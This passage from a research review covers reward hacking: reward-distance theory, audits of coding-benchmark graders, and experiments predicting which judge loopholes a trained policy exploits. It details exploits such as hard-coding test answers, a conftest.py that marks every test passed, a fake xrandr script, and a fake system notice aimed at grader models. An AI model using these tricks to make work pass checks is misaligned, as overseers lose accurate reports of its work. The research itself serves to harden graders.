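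Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found a further weakness in EPIC. Two rewards can have a distance above zero and still rank every policy identically in every environment. Their own family of distances uses the environment's transitions as well as the rewards, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. If the proxy $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, the true reward lost by moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ satisfies

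$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,(\max_\pi J_1-\min_\pi J_1)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. A matching lower limit guarantees that when the distance is large, some pair of policies really does have a large loss. EPIC can't provide such a guarantee, because it doesn't use the transitions. As Gleave and colleagues point out, if the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, no choice of reward can cause a loss.

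STARC distances also did better in experiments. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one version had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. For a simulated robot arm, distances estimated from samples were in the right order but too high. A reward and a copy with a potential-based bonus had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the true distance is zero.

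Both measures need the true reward, which a team unsure of its grader doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a more accurate stand-in once, even if it takes a lot of work, and comparing easier-to-build rewards with it. A reward's distance from the true reward can't exceed its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's own error. Zhang's extra tests served as the stand-in for MBPP, and their faults show that this error may not be small.

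STARC also needs the transitions, or at least samples of them. A team that uses an approximate simulation instead faces a version of the original problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers all policies that can change their behaviour over time. It shows that two sets of transitions will rank some pair of these policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all the policies identically or at least one makes them all equal.

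### How far it is safe to optimise

Training on an imperfect reward often helps at first and does harm later, a pattern researchers call Goodhart's law. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small artificial environments such as grids and trees, using random true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real graders.

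Optimising a proxy can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. One explanation uses the angle between the two rewards, which is one of the STARC distances. Policies correspond to points in a many-sided solid, and optimisation moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is within 90 degrees of the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards rise at first. When the path hits a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

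The coding task is small enough to follow this by hand. Start with equal shares of honest, special-casing and failing answers, and always change the shares in the direction that raises the grader's reward fastest:

| Grader pays for honest / special-casing / failing | Honest share when failures run out | Honest share at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 / 1 / 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 / 1.2 / 0 | 45% | 0% |

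Under both graders, the true reward rises while there are failures left to replace. If special-casing and honest answers get the same reward, the path then stops. If special-casing gets slightly more, the grader's reward can then rise only by replacing honest answers with special-casing ones, and the true reward falls to zero. Similarly, a careless program may get the same reward as a correct one, while a bonus word gets extra. GRPO doesn't follow this idealised path, so the shares are only illustrative.

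Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training in time. If the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the proxy's rate of gain per unit of change in the visit counts falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. For a limit of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate. In the second row of the table, the angle is about 69 degrees, so the threshold is 93% of the maximum. The rate drops from 100% to about 16% of the maximum when the failures run out, so training stops there, with 45% honest answers.

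In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than $\theta$, and estimating the angle requires some way to evaluate the true reward.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related theorem for methods with a single setting that controls how strongly they favour the proxy. Under its conditions, as that setting increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. This makes it easier to search for the best setting, but finding the reversal still requires measuring the true reward.

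### Can a program check every grader?

Even a tool that reads a grader only to report whether it accepts any wrong answer cannot be correct for every grader. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

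A short grader shows why. Here `mystery()` stands for any program that takes no input:

```python
def grade(output, gold):
    if output == gold:
        return True
    mystery()
    return True
```

This grader accepts a wrong answer exactly when `mystery()` finishes. A tool that could determine whether any such grader accepts a wrong answer could also determine whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

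The theorem only rules out a tool that always answers and is always right. It doesn't rule out a tool that sometimes reports "don't know" or raises false alarms. It also doesn't apply to a search for `exec` or another familiar fault, because such a search checks only the text of the code. When a tool finds a wrong answer that the grader accepts, running the grader on that answer proves the loophole exists.

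Time limits remove the theoretical obstacle for many real graders. If the grader stops after ten seconds and answers have a maximum length, a tool could in principle try every answer. In practice, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ answers of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check. The tool would also need a definition of a wrong answer, which the grader's code doesn't contain.

If a grader runs a fixed list of tests that doesn't cover every possible input, we can prove that it has a loophole without any tool. A correct program that is changed to give a wrong answer on one input outside the list still passes every test. This is true whether the list has three tests or the hundred or so in MBPP+, and whether the tests are hidden or visible. An audit of such a grader therefore has to look for wrong programs that a model might plausibly write.

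## How many loopholes an audit finds in real coding tasks

An audit can miss loopholes that a model would plausibly use, and it can report loopholes that don't exist. Ray's fuzzing study couldn't measure either error on real tasks, because he had planted the bugs himself. Rajan audited existing software-repair tasks, and several of his early results changed once he began checking each step by running code.

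### An attack on 49 repair tasks

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model reads the report, called an *issue*, and writes a patch. The grader then runs the tests that came with the original fix. Rajan took the first 50 tasks and dropped one because its reference solution failed in his setup. The remaining 49 come from only two projects, the astronomy library astropy and the web framework Django, so they aren't a representative sample.

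Rajan used a language model as the attacker, giving it the issue, the tests it had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, with instructions not to reproduce that solution. The model proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without resolving the issue, and Rajan ran those for which it reported fairly high confidence. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, across 14 tasks.

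To find out which passing patches were really wrong, Rajan first removed those that made the same changes to the text as the reference solution. For the rest, another model wrote a *probe*, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the inputs that the issue describes. He ran each probe twice on the reference solution, to discard inputs with unstable results, and then once on each patch. If a passing patch gives a different result on any remaining input, Rajan counts it as an exploit and the task as *hackable*. (This is a different property from the hackability in Skalse and colleagues' theorem.)

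On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had only rewritten the reference solution. The other 11 each had a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference solution, so 22.4% of the 49 tasks were hackable. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% because it left out this comparison.

Some of the exploits are blatant special-casing. In one task, documentation text should carry over from a parent class to its properties. Simplified, the attacker's patch does this:

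```python
if key == "bar":
    val.__doc__ = "BAR"
```

The name and the text both come from the test, so the patch fixes no other property. Another patch searches the call stack (the list of functions currently running) for the names of two test functions and changes its behaviour only if it finds them. A third returns the literal text `memoryview` for every input of a certain binary type.

Other exploits are arguable. One Django task changes how a function encodes special characters for web pages. The reference solution also updates a second function that decodes them, but the attacker's patches don't, so some text with apostrophes comes out differently. An ordinary programmer could easily make that mistake. Counting only the patches that look like hacks to a reader lowers the rate to 16.3%, and counting only differences on inputs described in the issue lowers it to 8.2%.

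### A stronger attacker

Rajan repeated the attack three times with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it the reference solution. The table gives the number of tasks out of 49 in each run, with average percentages in brackets:

| Attacker | Some patch passes | Some passing patch differs from the reference | It differs on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
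| Sonnet 5.5 | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

The tests were the same throughout, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tasks. The three runs that included the reference solution found similar numbers of hackable tasks, but not always the same ones. Rajan's counts imply that, of the 35 tasks they found in total, 21 appeared in all three runs, eight in two and six in only one. Each run therefore missed six or seven tasks that another run of the same attack found.

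When the attacker model couldn't see the reference solution, it often wrote the correct fix by accident. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 (31%) matched the reference, compared with 4% when it could see the reference and avoid it. It named one of the matching patches "Copy right matrix (minimal true fix)". When a bug needs only a small repair, the shortest passing patch is often the correct one, though some fixes may also have come from the model's training data. Counting every passing patch as an exploit would have flagged 72 tasks over these three runs instead of 47.

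The 32.0% figure is probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, because a policy doesn't normally see the reference solution. But the attacker had instructions to cheat, so even this figure doesn't estimate how often a policy would cheat. No person has read any of the 179 patches by Sonnet 5.5 that behaved differently from the reference, so some may be valid alternative fixes.

### Wrong patches that had already earned reward

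Rajan also checked patches that developers had used to train a model. SWE-smith, which makes repair tasks by inserting bugs into working software, released 5,016 *trajectories*, or records of an agent's work. They were selected because their patches passed the tests, and the developers trained SWE-agent-LM-32B to imitate them. The tests therefore determined which behaviour the model learned from, although this wasn't reinforcement learning.

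The probes gave a clear result for 873 of the patches, each from a different task. None was textually identical to the reference solution.

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| A model reviewer judges it wrong | 60 | 6.9% |

More than half of the 169 differences were harmless, such as results in a different order or different random numbers. In 15 cases, the rewarded patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution. The reference solutions are therefore an imperfect standard, like the extra tests in Zhang's MBPP experiment.

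A second reviewer, which didn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and flagged 32 others. The rate is 6.4% counting only the patches both reviewers flagged, and 10.5% counting those flagged by either. No person labelled any of the cases, and all the reviewers came from one model family, so they may make the same mistakes.

Some of the 60 wrong patches would be worrying training examples. One checks for the test's random seeds and looks up the answers in a table. Another removes the HTTPS and signature checks from a login service. Rajan found somewhat lower rates of wrong patches in two other training sets, 5.4% of 485 in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

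These rates are much lower than 57.8% because they measure something different. A task counts as hackable if a determined attacker can find one exploit, even if nearly every ordinary attempt that passes is correct.

### Loopholes that the attack missed

Ordinary attempts can also reveal loopholes that a deliberate attack misses. Rajan attacked each of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, a newer programming benchmark, twice, once with the agent's normal view and once with the tests visible as well, and found exploits on nine. He then examined 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted on 103 tasks he hadn't already fixed or excluded.

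Twelve of those patches, across eight tasks, were wrong. Each fails a new test that the reference solution passes. The attack had therefore found at most nine of the 17 tasks known to have a usable loophole. More tasks may have one, because Rajan confirmed only cases that several model reviews agreed on. This is some of the best evidence about how much an audit misses, because it compares an attack with patches that models wrote while trying to do the task.

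*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Zhang's MBPP experiment, flagged more DeepSWE tasks with a mechanical method. It deleted one block of changes at a time from each reference solution and ran the tests again. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. Some of the deleted blocks may matter little, so the 36 cases may not all be as serious as Rajan's exploits.

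The two approaches can also find different faults. Rajan ran an automated attack on 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, and it succeeded on none of them. He then damaged the reference outputs of 40 tasks in simple ways, such as scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and five graders that the attack hadn't exploited accepted clearly wrong results. One accepted a table in which every location was "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value.

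### Why leaderboards can't validate an audit

If an audit has correctly identified tasks with weak tests, models should pass those tasks unusually often. Rajan checked this against 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28 tasks in its first run, and models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions.

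This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because task difficulty is a simpler explanation. The attacker can reveal a loophole only on tasks where it can write a passing patch, and other models also find those tasks easier. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 tasks in that run, with or without an exploit, and flagging all 32 gives nearly the same gap, 27.1 points.

It is fairer to compare the pass rates of hackable tasks with those of other tasks that the attacker could pass. With one run, Rajan couldn't distinguish the hackable tasks from a random selection of passable ones ($p=0.09$). Pooling three runs gave modest evidence of an additional effect ($p=0.014$). The comparison was limited because only four of the 39 tasks that the attacker passed in any run were not hackable.

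The agreement between submissions is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If a few flagged tasks happen to be easy, nearly every model will pass flagged tasks more often than unflagged ones. The first version of the audit mistakenly flagged the three tasks with no real exploit, and under those flags 123 of 134 submissions passed flagged tasks more often, by 14.1 points on average. Removing the three mistakes made the audit more accurate but reduced the gap to 7.6 points.

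### The same benchmarks under other attacks

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They gave three leading models 1,968 tasks set in a computer terminal and told them to pass without doing the work. The models couldn't see the grader's source code, but they found exploits on 323 tasks, or 16%.

One task asks for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The grader runs `xrandr`, which lists the available resolutions. One exploit replaces `xrandr` with a script that prints the three required lines. Agents found two other exploits for the same task, so blocking the fake program would have left it hackable.

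Zhong and colleagues used a language model to judge which passing attempts were hacks. It classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks, so here too, models told to cheat sometimes did the task properly. A manual check of 49 hackable tasks found no false alarms. This suggests that false alarms don't inflate the 16% figure much, but the check couldn't detect hacks that the judge missed.

BenchJack, the auditing tool that Wang and colleagues built, produced far higher rates. It reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and a working exploit for each benchmark. Nine of the exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

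The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is a nine-line file called `conftest.py`. Pytest, which runs the tests, automatically loads any file with that name. This one changes every test result to "passed". The grader restores the original test files before running them, but it doesn't remove new files the agent has added.

Two benchmarks appear in more than one of these audits:

| Benchmark | Audit | What the attacker did | Tasks with an exploit |
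|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Rajan, Sonnet 4 | Wrote wrong patches | 22.4% of 49 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 | Wrote wrong patches | 57.8% of 49 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wang and colleagues | Used a flaw shared by all tasks | Nearly all of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench | Zhong and colleagues | Looked for shortcuts without seeing the grader | 15% of 89 |
| Terminal-Bench | Wang and colleagues | Read the grader and used a shared flaw | Nearly all of 89 |

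These results are compatible because Rajan's attacker looked for gaps in the tests of individual tasks, whereas BenchJack looked for faults in the system that runs them. A task can therefore pass one kind of audit even though the other would find an exploit immediately.

The number of flaws is also a poor guide to the number of hackable tasks. Most of BenchJack's findings affect either a single task or a whole benchmark, so one shared flaw can make more tasks hackable than dozens of single-task flaws. Many of the 219 flaws were probably identified only by the coding agent reading the source code, without a working exploit to confirm them, since Wang and colleagues needed only one such exploit per benchmark.

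### Repairs that reject correct work

One way to fix an exploit found in an audit is to add a test that catches it. Rajan had a model write such tests and ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. One asserted that a function for encoding special characters should decode them. Others used wrong import paths or passed the same argument twice.

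He then had a model judge decide whether each test blocked the exploit it targeted. Across four versions of the repair process, he could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases, the test rejected the reference solution. In the other 16, it accepted both the reference and the exploit. Discarding tests that fail on the reference removes the first kind of error, but the judge was still wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts.

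In one of the four versions, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The first version of Rajan's paper had relied on such verdicts and reported repairs on nine of 11 tasks. His software also had two bugs that produced no error message, one of which made most of the repair runs target the wrong exploits.

Checking every new test on both the reference and the exploit works much better. Rajan's later search of the SWE-smith data brought the number of wrong patches to 324, and he produced a working test for 290 of them. Those tests don't rule out other exploits. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 hours of engineering time repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan attacked the repaired version and still found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One exploit, for a task that asks for a program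 to rewrite search queries, is a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Zhong and colleagues automated the repair of graders with a *hacker-fixer loop*. One model looks for an exploit, and a second changes the grader to block it. A third then tries to solve the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if that attempt passes. On 77 terminal tasks, the loop reduced a stronger attacker's success rate from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

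In their experiment on KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics processors, they replaced the honest solver with a fixed reference solution to save time. The final grader blocked every attack in their evaluation, but it also blocked every honest attempt because it banned a standard method of submitting code. The reference solution didn't use that method, so it didn't reveal the problem. After a further repair, 98% of one model's honest attempts passed, and the attacks still failed.

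Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency when models write whole graders. On 33 terminal tasks, graders from their own system rejected 89% of damaged solutions but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In training, such a grader would often withhold reward from correct work.

Adding tests cannot close every loophole. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. In the container where the grader runs, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

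### Reading the grader or running it

The value of reading reward code depends on how many loopholes the reader notices. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with static security scanners. A scanner can detect that a program checks a web address against a list of permitted sites, but it usually can't determine whether the check works. If the program decodes the address after checking it, the decoded version may lead to a site that isn't on the list. OpenAI therefore has its security agent test suspected faults by running code. This is only an analogy, because the article explains a product and gives no measurements for graders.

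Reading the grader's source code helps an attacker find ideas. On one KernelBench task, the score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. An attacker that could read the grader slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without the source code found this trick.

Zhong and colleagues also compared defences built with and without letting the attacker read the grader. When it couldn't, and repairs weren't shared between tasks, 20% of later attacks by a stronger model still succeeded, compared with none when it could. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), a follow-up, gives the attacker the grader's code throughout. In Rajan's attacks on two recent terminal benchmarks, every exploit that succeeded in one attempt came from an attacker that had read the tests.

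In these experiments the attacker reads the code and then tries out its ideas. The *Veritas* project comes closer to measuring reading alone. It used a model to inspect 82 grading programs, about 43,000 lines of code, from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Suspected by the first model | 723 |
| Left after a second model tried to refute them | 158 |
| Tested with a constructed answer | 70 |
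| Confirmed | 36 |
| Refuted | 2 |
| No clear result | 32 |

Most of the findings without a clear result came from tasks where the reference solution didn't get full marks in the test setup. Of the 38 clear results, 95% confirmed the finding, so a model's reading of grader code can be quite reliable after a strict filter. The first model's raw list was much less useful. The second model rejected 565 of its findings, usually on the grounds that the behaviour was intended or the fault was exaggerated. It attributed only 4% of the rejections to misread code or invented numbers.

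In one confirmed fault, the grader for a data-processing task compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. Assigning every transaction to "unknown customer" therefore gets full marks. Zhang and colleagues classify 91 of the 158 findings as making the grader too lenient and 29 as making it too strict, so not all of the findings are loopholes.

Running code to test the findings confirmed faults in 27 of the 82 graders. The count rises to 62 if it includes findings that the second model did not reject but that were never run. Neither figure measures how many faults both models missed or how many real faults the second model rejected.

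*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often a reader misses flaws in the tests. Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the written description, so a patch could pass only by violating it. A model judge could inspect the code and tests and use programming tools. By majority vote over five verdicts, it missed the conflict in 39.8% of the altered tasks. It also wrongly reported conflicts in 2.3% of the unaltered tasks.

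SpecGuard translates the description and the tests into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and looks for a contradiction. It wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks, gave no verdict on 34.9%, and caught the remaining 57.0%, slightly fewer than the judge's 60.2%. Its advantage is that it more often gives no verdict when uncertain, and can prove many of the conflicts it reports. Neither result applies directly to ordinary loopholes, where the problem is usually a missing test, which may well be harder to notice than a contradictory one.

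*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports a related trade-off in checking simulated websites used for training. Fixed rules raised few false alarms but missed many defects, while a single check by a language model found more of them but led to more mistaken repairs.

Some faults are barely visible in the source code. The MCP-Atlas benchmark uses one language model to judge the answers to all 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues submitted identical answers twice, with the judge's random sampling turned off, its verdict changed on 72 tasks.

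No one seems to have published a direct test in which people or models read grader code and list the loopholes they expect to matter, and researchers then compare that list with what a policy exploits in later training. Lyu and colleagues do compare forecasts with later exploits, but their forecasts come from running model judges and sampling the policy.

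## Which known loopholes a policy goes on to exploit

A list of loopholes would be more useful if a team knew which ones its policy would exploit. The policy won't necessarily exploit the ones that the reward code accepts most often.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested a small language model as a judge of answers to maths problems, both off the shelf and after extra training in checking answers. The training made the judge more accurate, but both versions were easy to fool. The off-the-shelf judge accepted lone symbols on 23.6% of problems and gibberish on 20.8%, while the trained judge accepted them on 29.5% and 10.6%.

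Each judge then helped train a 7-billion-parameter policy by ruling on the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Only the trained judge led to reward hacking. After about 450 steps the rewards surged, because the policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. The paper suggests that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the other judge. Lyu and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the outcome depends on which bad answers the policy already produces and how often the judge accepts those answers.

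### The exposure score

Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two frequencies. If the policy produces pattern $f$ in a share $\hat p_f$ of its answers before training, the judge accepts that pattern a share $\mathrm{FPR}_f$ of the time, and each training step has $N$ rollouts, the pattern's *exposure* is

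$$\text{exposure}_f=N\,\hat p_f\,\mathrm{FPR}_f$$

This is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training. Here are two invented loopholes, with the 256 rollouts per step that Lyu and colleagues use:

| | Loophole A | Loophole B |
|---|---:|---:|
| How often the judge accepts it | 90% | 30% |
| How often the policy tries it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Exposure | 0.0023 | 0.77 |
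| Rewarded exploits in 300 steps, at the starting rate | 0.7 | 230 |

B's exposure is 333 times as high as A's, although an audit of the judge alone would rank A as the bigger problem. The policy would try A only about once in 390 steps, which is longer than the whole run, while B would earn a reward in most steps.

### Making the patterns common enough to study

Lyu and colleagues tested the score on 14 patterns, nearly all from *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, a fake system notice that tells the grader to approve the answer, and a claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer correct.

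Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fitted any of these patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the combined exposure would be below 0.03, or about eight rewarded exploits in 300 steps.

To get exploitation within a short run, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three starting policies, so every pattern appeared at all three rates, regardless of how often the judges accepted it. Then they sampled each policy to measure its propensity for each pattern.

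They used seven judges. The four core judges included the two compared above and xVerify, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. They held back the other three to test whether the results would transfer. They also made a hard pool of problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time, and an easy pool, which it solved 76% of the time. The judge's verdict was the only reward.

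The main experiment had 36 runs. Twenty-four used the core judges, nine used the held-back judges on hard problems, and three were controls that started from a policy with no added patterns.

### Which pattern came first

Twelve of the main runs led to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues checked whether the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure, the highest acceptance rate or the highest propensity:

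| Score | Correct first pattern, of 12 runs | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would give 0.5. The acceptance rate alone has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure. Auditing the judge therefore separates exploited patterns from the rest quite well, but is much worse at identifying which one the policy will exploit first.

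A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading predictor of whether the policy would exploit that judge, with an AUROC of 0.379, where 0.5 is chance. The trained judge from the earlier paper was again both more accurate and more vulnerable than its off-the-shelf counterpart. It accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the off-the-shelf judge. On hard problems, the policy exploited the trained judge in all three runs and the off-the-shelf judge in only one.

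In the main runs, no policy came to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Of the 13 hard-pool runs whose top pattern reached that threshold, 12 led to exploitation, while none of the eight below it did. Lyu and colleagues set the threshold using the core runs, so the held-back judges are a fairer test, and it predicted the outcome correctly in eight of nine runs with those judges. The threshold probably depends on run length, since a rarer pattern has more time to spread in a longer run.

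Chance may also matter more than these results suggest. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, ten runs against the same kind of judge differed only in their random seeds, but the policy collapsed in five of them, mostly into empty answers.

The data don't establish that simply multiplying propensity by acceptance is the right formula. Lyu and colleagues tried weighting the two factors differently, and every ratio of weights from 0.46 to 1.66 still ranked all 12 winners first. All 12 predictions were also correct when they used the doses from fine-tuning instead of the measured propensities. The experiment is good evidence that both factors matter, but weaker evidence that sampling can detect small differences in propensity in an ordinary model. The 12 runs also share just three starting policies.

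### What else earns reward

No run on easy problems led to exploitation, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. Exposure counts rewarded exploits but doesn't account for how often the policy's other answers earn reward. On the easy problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers early in training, compared with 19% to 23% on the hard ones, so an accepted exploit gained a much smaller advantage.

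Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that allows for this. If the judge accepts a share $q_0$ of the starting policy's answers, the score is

$$\hat p_f\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_f-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

The fraction is the average advantage of an answer with the pattern, and it is negative if the judge accepts such answers less often than the policy's typical answer. The judge accepts loophole B 30% of the time, so B's score is positive when $q_0$ is 21% but negative when $q_0$ is 65%. Training on easy problems would therefore make B rarer. Loophole A still has a positive score on those problems, but the policy almost never tries it.

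This second score raised the AUROC on the core runs to 0.993, mainly by ranking the patterns on easy problems lower. To use it, a team would also need to measure the judge's acceptance rate on a sample of the policy's ordinary answers.

### Predictions recorded before training

Before ten more training runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded which pattern they expected the policy to exploit in each. Nine of the ten predictions were correct.

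In four of these runs, Lyu and colleagues masked one pattern, meaning that a rule rejected it whatever the judge decided. This imitates a team patching a known loophole. They chose cases where exposure and the acceptance rate predicted different patterns. Exposure predicted correctly in three of the four runs, and the acceptance rate in none.

Two of the three successes were fairly easy. Each masked run repeated an earlier one with the same policy, judge and seed, and in these two the earlier winner was left unmasked and won again. The other two runs masked the earlier winner, and exposure predicted the new winner in only one of them. The runs were also chosen because exposure and the acceptance rate disagreed, so the acceptance rate had to be wrong whenever exposure was right.

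In the run where the prediction failed, exposure predicted that the policy would exploit the fake system notice. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the notice added only four percentage points and never spread. The policy instead learned to claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. Exposure had ranked this claim third and the second score had ranked it second, so both scores were wrong.

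Patching the old winner bought little time. The first exploitation came only 10 and 20 steps later than it had without the patch.

The other six runs were a cleaner test. They started from new policies with only two added patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. Lyu and colleagues ran each pair twice, and these are the figures for the first run of each:

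| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced algorithms" claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| | Unnamed theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unnamed theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | |

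All six times, the policy went on to exploit the pattern with the higher exposure. Predictions from the acceptance rate alone would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and predictions from propensity alone would have been wrong for the third.

The cases were also clear-cut by design. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if the top pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's and the ranking held up when they resampled the data. They dropped one planned pair because its ranking was too uncertain. The perfect record therefore doesn't show that exposure can predict which pattern a policy will exploit when the top two have similar exposure.

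### Later exploits and unlisted ones

A policy may later switch from the first pattern it exploits to another. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs in the table, the other pattern replaced the initial winner before step 300. Once the initial winner makes up most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate. A pattern that the judge accepts more often then earns more than average and can spread if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the other pattern had disappeared from the outputs, so the initial winner stayed.

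Exposure also covers only the patterns that someone thought to measure. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports an exploit that its designers discovered only during training, so they couldn't have calculated its exposure beforehand. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. A check on the style of the output fixed the problem. Lyu and colleagues' own test is also narrow, covering one small policy, integer answers to maths problems and runs of 300 steps.

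### Discovering a bias and exploiting it

The patterns in these experiments replace an honest answer, but a judge can also favour a feature that an honest answer could include, such as a confident tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such biases with a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each response against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature.

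In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained with a bonus for one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. Each bonus was tested on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking.

The study separates a bias's *discoverability* (how soon the policy starts to exploit it) from its *exploitability* (how fast the exploitation then grows). It relates discoverability to how common the feature is in successful answers compared with unsuccessful ones, measured by an *odds ratio*. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

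| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation starts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

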